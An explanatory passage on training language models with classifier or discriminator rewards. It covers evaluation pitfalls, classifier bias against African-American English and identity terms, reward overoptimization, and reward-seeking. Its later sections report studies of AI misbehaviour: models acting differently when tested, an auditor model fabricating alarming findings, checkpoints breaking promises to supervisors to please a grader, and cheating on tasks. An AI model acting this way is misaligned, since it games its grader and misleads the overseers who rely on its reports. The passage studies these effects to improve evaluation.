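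Drawing half the student's examples from recent steps makes the score less sensitive to the latest batch. In the run that Ma and colleagues tracked, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Average scores were 1 to 2 points higher than with GAD. However, old responses also bias the reward. Suppose the student now matches the teacher by answering A 80% of the time, but only 20% of its stored responses are A. The mixture is then evenly split, so A still scores 1.39 higher than the alternative, which pushes the student past the teacher. The store covers only about 16 steps, so this bias should usually be small.

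A discriminator can still provide a useful reward when its accuracy is near chance. In the multiplication task, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors. If 95% of the model's answers are correct, and therefore identical to the reference answers, even a perfect discriminator can be right only 52.5% of the time, but it can still penalise the 5% that are wrong.

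PARED's best result is harder to explain. After SFT, the discriminator could barely separate Qwen's responses from the demonstrations, with an AUC of 0.52. Further training raised the win rate but also increased the distance between the responses and the demonstrations, measured across the eight features, from 0.008 to 0.024. So the improvement didn't come from a closer overall match on those features. The judge may have favored the slightly longer responses, but length alone can't explain the result, because the model that averaged 1,480 tokens did much worse.

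## How the results are measured and what else changes in the model

The seven cases used different judges as well as different losses, so their main results can't be ranked against one another. People judged GPT-2's stories, while the classifier used to select the training pairs for Gemma 3 1B also scored its final replies.

| Case | Source of the label | Second-stage loss | Training text | Judge of the result |
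|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2020 | Classifier trained on labelled story sentences | Cross-entropy, enlarged for rejected sentences | Fresh samples | People |
| CRINGE, 2022 | Toxicity classifier | Penalty on each token of rejected replies, plus cross-entropy on accepted ones | Fixed data, then a round of new replies | The training classifier, then Perspective |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Reward model trained on human rankings | PPO with a KL penalty | Fresh samples | People, with Perspective for toxicity |
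| BCO, 2024 | Thumbs-style labels made from annotators' scores and preferences | Binary cross-entropy on the implicit reward | Fixed data | Language models |
| Gemma 3 1B, 2025 | Toxicity classifier, or probes trained on its labels | DPO | Fixed pairs of the model's own replies | The training classifier |
| Safe completions, 2025 | Graders for safety and helpfulness | Reinforcement learning on the product of two scores | Fresh samples | Graders and people |
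| PARED, 2026 | Discriminator between demonstrations and the model's responses | GRPO on the log of its probability | Fresh samples | A language model |

### Why the training classifier overstates success

Suppose a model writes a toxic reply 20% of the time. A classifier catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so it flags 22% of all replies. If training then removes every kind of reply that the classifier flags, the toxicity rate measured with that classifier falls to zero, but 2.6% of the model's replies are still toxic because the classifier misses them.

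A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag 7.2% of the new replies. About two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms, up from 18% before training. An independent classifier is therefore better than the one used in training, but a person still has to read the replies it flags.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found this pattern in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed from its pretraining data the documents that Perspective scored as toxic, filtered its output with a separate classifier, and steered its activations away from toxicity. They also combined these methods. For toxic prompts, the chance that Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations fell from 87% to as little as 8%.

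Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic. However, after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Some errors occurred because the test scored only 20 tokens, which could cut off a word and leave a fragment such as "ass". The scores tended to match human ratings better when the samples were longer.

### What a sound evaluation includes

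An independent judge should be trained on different labels from the training classifier, because a judge trained on the same labels will probably share that classifier's mistakes. User feedback has the same weakness. For example, OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also used to train the model.

Human raters should not know which model wrote a response, and ideally should not have supplied the training labels. They also disagree with each other. Ratings of Welbl and colleagues' original model had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.49, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

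Human raters can also miss a loss of ability. Welbl and colleagues' strictest data filter lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet the raters saw differences of at most 4% in how grammatical, comprehensible and consistent the detoxified text was. Evaluations need capability tests to detect this kind of damage and, to detect over-refusal, harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

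Testing only for the fault that training targets is not enough, because other faults can get worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani deliberately gave open models faults, then trained the models to be more consistent, mostly by fine-tuning them on their own outputs. This usually reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). But sycophancy rose in most runs of each of the seven methods they tried.

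Africa and Mani also prove that if faults are more common among a model's high-scoring answers, choosing the highest-scoring answers makes faults more common in the training data. Developers can check for this condition before training. Suppose 20% of answers in the lower-scoring half have a fault and 30% in the upper half, for an overall rate of 25%. The higher-scoring of two random answers comes from the upper half 75% of the time, which raises the rate to 27.5%, and with many candidates it approaches 30%. In their experiments, though, selection explained little of the fall in reward hacking. Much of the fall came from fine-tuning on model-written answers, so these results are better evidence about the SFT loss than about a classifier-based one.

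A good result from one training run may not recur. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran GRPO 60 times from the same small Qwen model, with the same prompts in the same order. The reward was the model's own 0-to-9 rating of each answer. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a reward without criteria leaves more room for drift than a toxicity score does. Still, most of the comparisons in the seven cases rest on one run per method, so their error bars omit the variation between runs, which can be large. Africa and Mani used five random seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters but were able to use only one for their 70-billion-parameter models.

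Recent models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. An independent judge doesn't solve this problem, because the model may still respond differently to real users.

### Harmless text by and about minority groups

Classifiers make more errors on some kinds of harmless text than on others. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways and tested it on harmless tweets. One set was in African-American English, a second had the same content in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and a third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

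With PPLM, which uses a classifier's gradient to steer the model's activations during generation, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets about minorities. With GeDi, which adjusts the model's probabilities using a second language model, the gap depended on the strength of the adjustment. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English for the original GPT-2, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting tested. Training on news-site comments and testing on tweets probably caused some of the general rise in perplexity, but that doesn't explain why the results differed so much between matched tweets in two dialects.

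Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-aligned English, and these continuations were especially likely to change the subject.

Welbl and colleagues found similar gaps after filtering the pretraining data. Their original model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414 per token. Filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering but the largest increase afterward.

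Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Among the continuations from Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

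Neither study tested a second-stage loss, so the harm they found is attributable to the classifiers and their labels rather than to a training stage. One of Xu and colleagues' methods fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments labelled non-toxic, which is close to SFT. Choosing demonstrations with a biased classifier can therefore cause the same harm as using its scores in a loss.

Reinforcement learning could greatly enlarge a small bias in the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless sentence a 0.1 probability of being toxic, and 0.4 after somebody adds the word "gay". If the reward is minus this probability, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers the ratio of the second sentence's probability to the first's by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, compared with the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only about 1.35.

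This kind of change may barely affect perplexity. If an output filter lets through one in ten texts about women and nearly all other texts, a 100-token text about a woman becomes up to ten times less likely, but its loss per token rises by at most $\ln(10)/100$, or about 0.023. Welbl and colleagues give the general limit as $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens that the filter accepts with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. A small difference in loss therefore doesn't show that a model writes about two groups equally often.

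Automatic scores can also mislead in the other direction. After detoxification, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 22% of African-American English prompts and 14% of White-aligned prompts. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, which were not clearly different.

Both studies are from 2021, and the largest model in either had 1.4 billion parameters, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in current chatbots. The judge's biases still matter with newer methods. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass from a judge to the model it trains through the scores alone.

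### Scores that rise while quality falls

Even an unbiased classifier's score can become a poor measure of response quality if a model is trained to maximise it for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true standard in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the policy's responses with the gold model.

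The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score's gain closely followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setting, and $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty. Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The table uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are invented, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 0.6 for each unit of $d$. (Gao and colleagues found that the proxy scores eventually grew roughly in a straight line.)

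| KL divergence | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 7.3 | 0 |

A developer who could see only the proxy column would have no reason to stop at 20.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N using samples of up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

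Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the quality, 75% of the apparent gain is real. Noise alone never turns the gain into a loss, so the decline must have another cause, such as the policy learning to produce unusual responses that the proxy scores too highly. This happened with the length shortcut in the PARED experiments.

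Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Every policy had already been through SFT before the gold score declined, so the second stage caused the decline. However, the gold score came from a reward model, and human ratings might have peaked at a different point.

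DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the win rate from declining.

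Language-model judges can be exploited in the same way. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, Haiku learned to make up alarming ones. With a yes-or-no reward, it stated conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but keeping false accusations rare also required training on models with no hidden bad behaviour. Refusal training has the same need for harmless examples.

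### Models that learn to please their grader

Over-optimisation can happen even if the policy has no representation of a grader, but a capable model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

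The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The starting models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

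| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the separate rates, because documents about honesty can make a model more honest whichever preference they attribute to the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, how often the models sided with each changed comparatively little. Models can also learn to side with the grader from training that rewards cheating on tests. After such training, the average shift towards the grader's preference in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

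Since the checkpoints come from the same run, reinforcement learning is the likely cause of the increase. But the training was for capabilities, so the result doesn't show that rewards from a toxicity classifier would have the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the increase.

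Varied training tasks may be one reason why reward-seeking spreads in some runs. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse reinforcement learning makes this more likely, even if reward-seeking starts out very rare. As a simpler illustration, suppose a run has 100 steps, and a strategy's odds grow by 10% each time it earns a reward. If every step uses the same environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and of a general habit of guessing what the grader wants both grow about 14,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the 100 steps cover 100 different environments, the odds of each trick grow by only 10%, while those of the general habit still grow about 14,000-fold.

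Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It offers a way to test arguments such as the claim that more varied training favours reward-seeking. If that claim is right, adding more varied training examples, the usual remedy for a shortcut, will be less reliable against reward-seeking. An example penalises reward-seeking only if the grader makes an error on it that the developer notices.

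*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, the change in behaviour is good news, but a model would also cheat less if it predicted that its grader would catch it.

### Less varied and less human-like output

Training on a reward can narrow a model's output even when the reward is accurate. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B 20% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Both methods get a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.7. The policy gradient raises the logit for A by 0.5 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.15, and for B by 0.2 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.06. After one step, A is 2.7 times as likely as B, up from 2.5 times, though B is just as correct. Many such steps can nearly eliminate B.

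*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses such losses, which it calls strategy collapse. Its equation for the change in a solution's probability also includes that probability as a factor, so rewards tend to strengthen solutions that are already common. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier, training only on correct answers had this effect, and the model solved fewer problems within 256 tries. Those runs differed only in the second-stage training, so that stage caused the loss.

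Post-trained models also predict people's behaviour less well. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families nearly always did worse after post-training.

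The average differences were 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual convention, which counts 0.2 as small, but they are growing. For instruction-following Qwen models, the difference rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The raw pretrained models improved over the same period, so the widening gap doesn't mean that newer models know less about people.

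Lower diversity is only part of the explanation. Binz and colleagues found that a model's first choice matched people's responses less often after post-training, which would not happen if post-training merely made the model more certain of that choice. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Training a model to reason correctly may remove its ability to predict typical human mistakes, which would be a drawback only for some uses. Describing the participant in the prompt, for example by age and nationality, made almost no difference.

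These comparisons measure post-training as a whole, so they can't show how much SFT and the later stages are each responsible. They do show that the choice of training data matters. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted people's behaviour in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than it did before fine-tuning.
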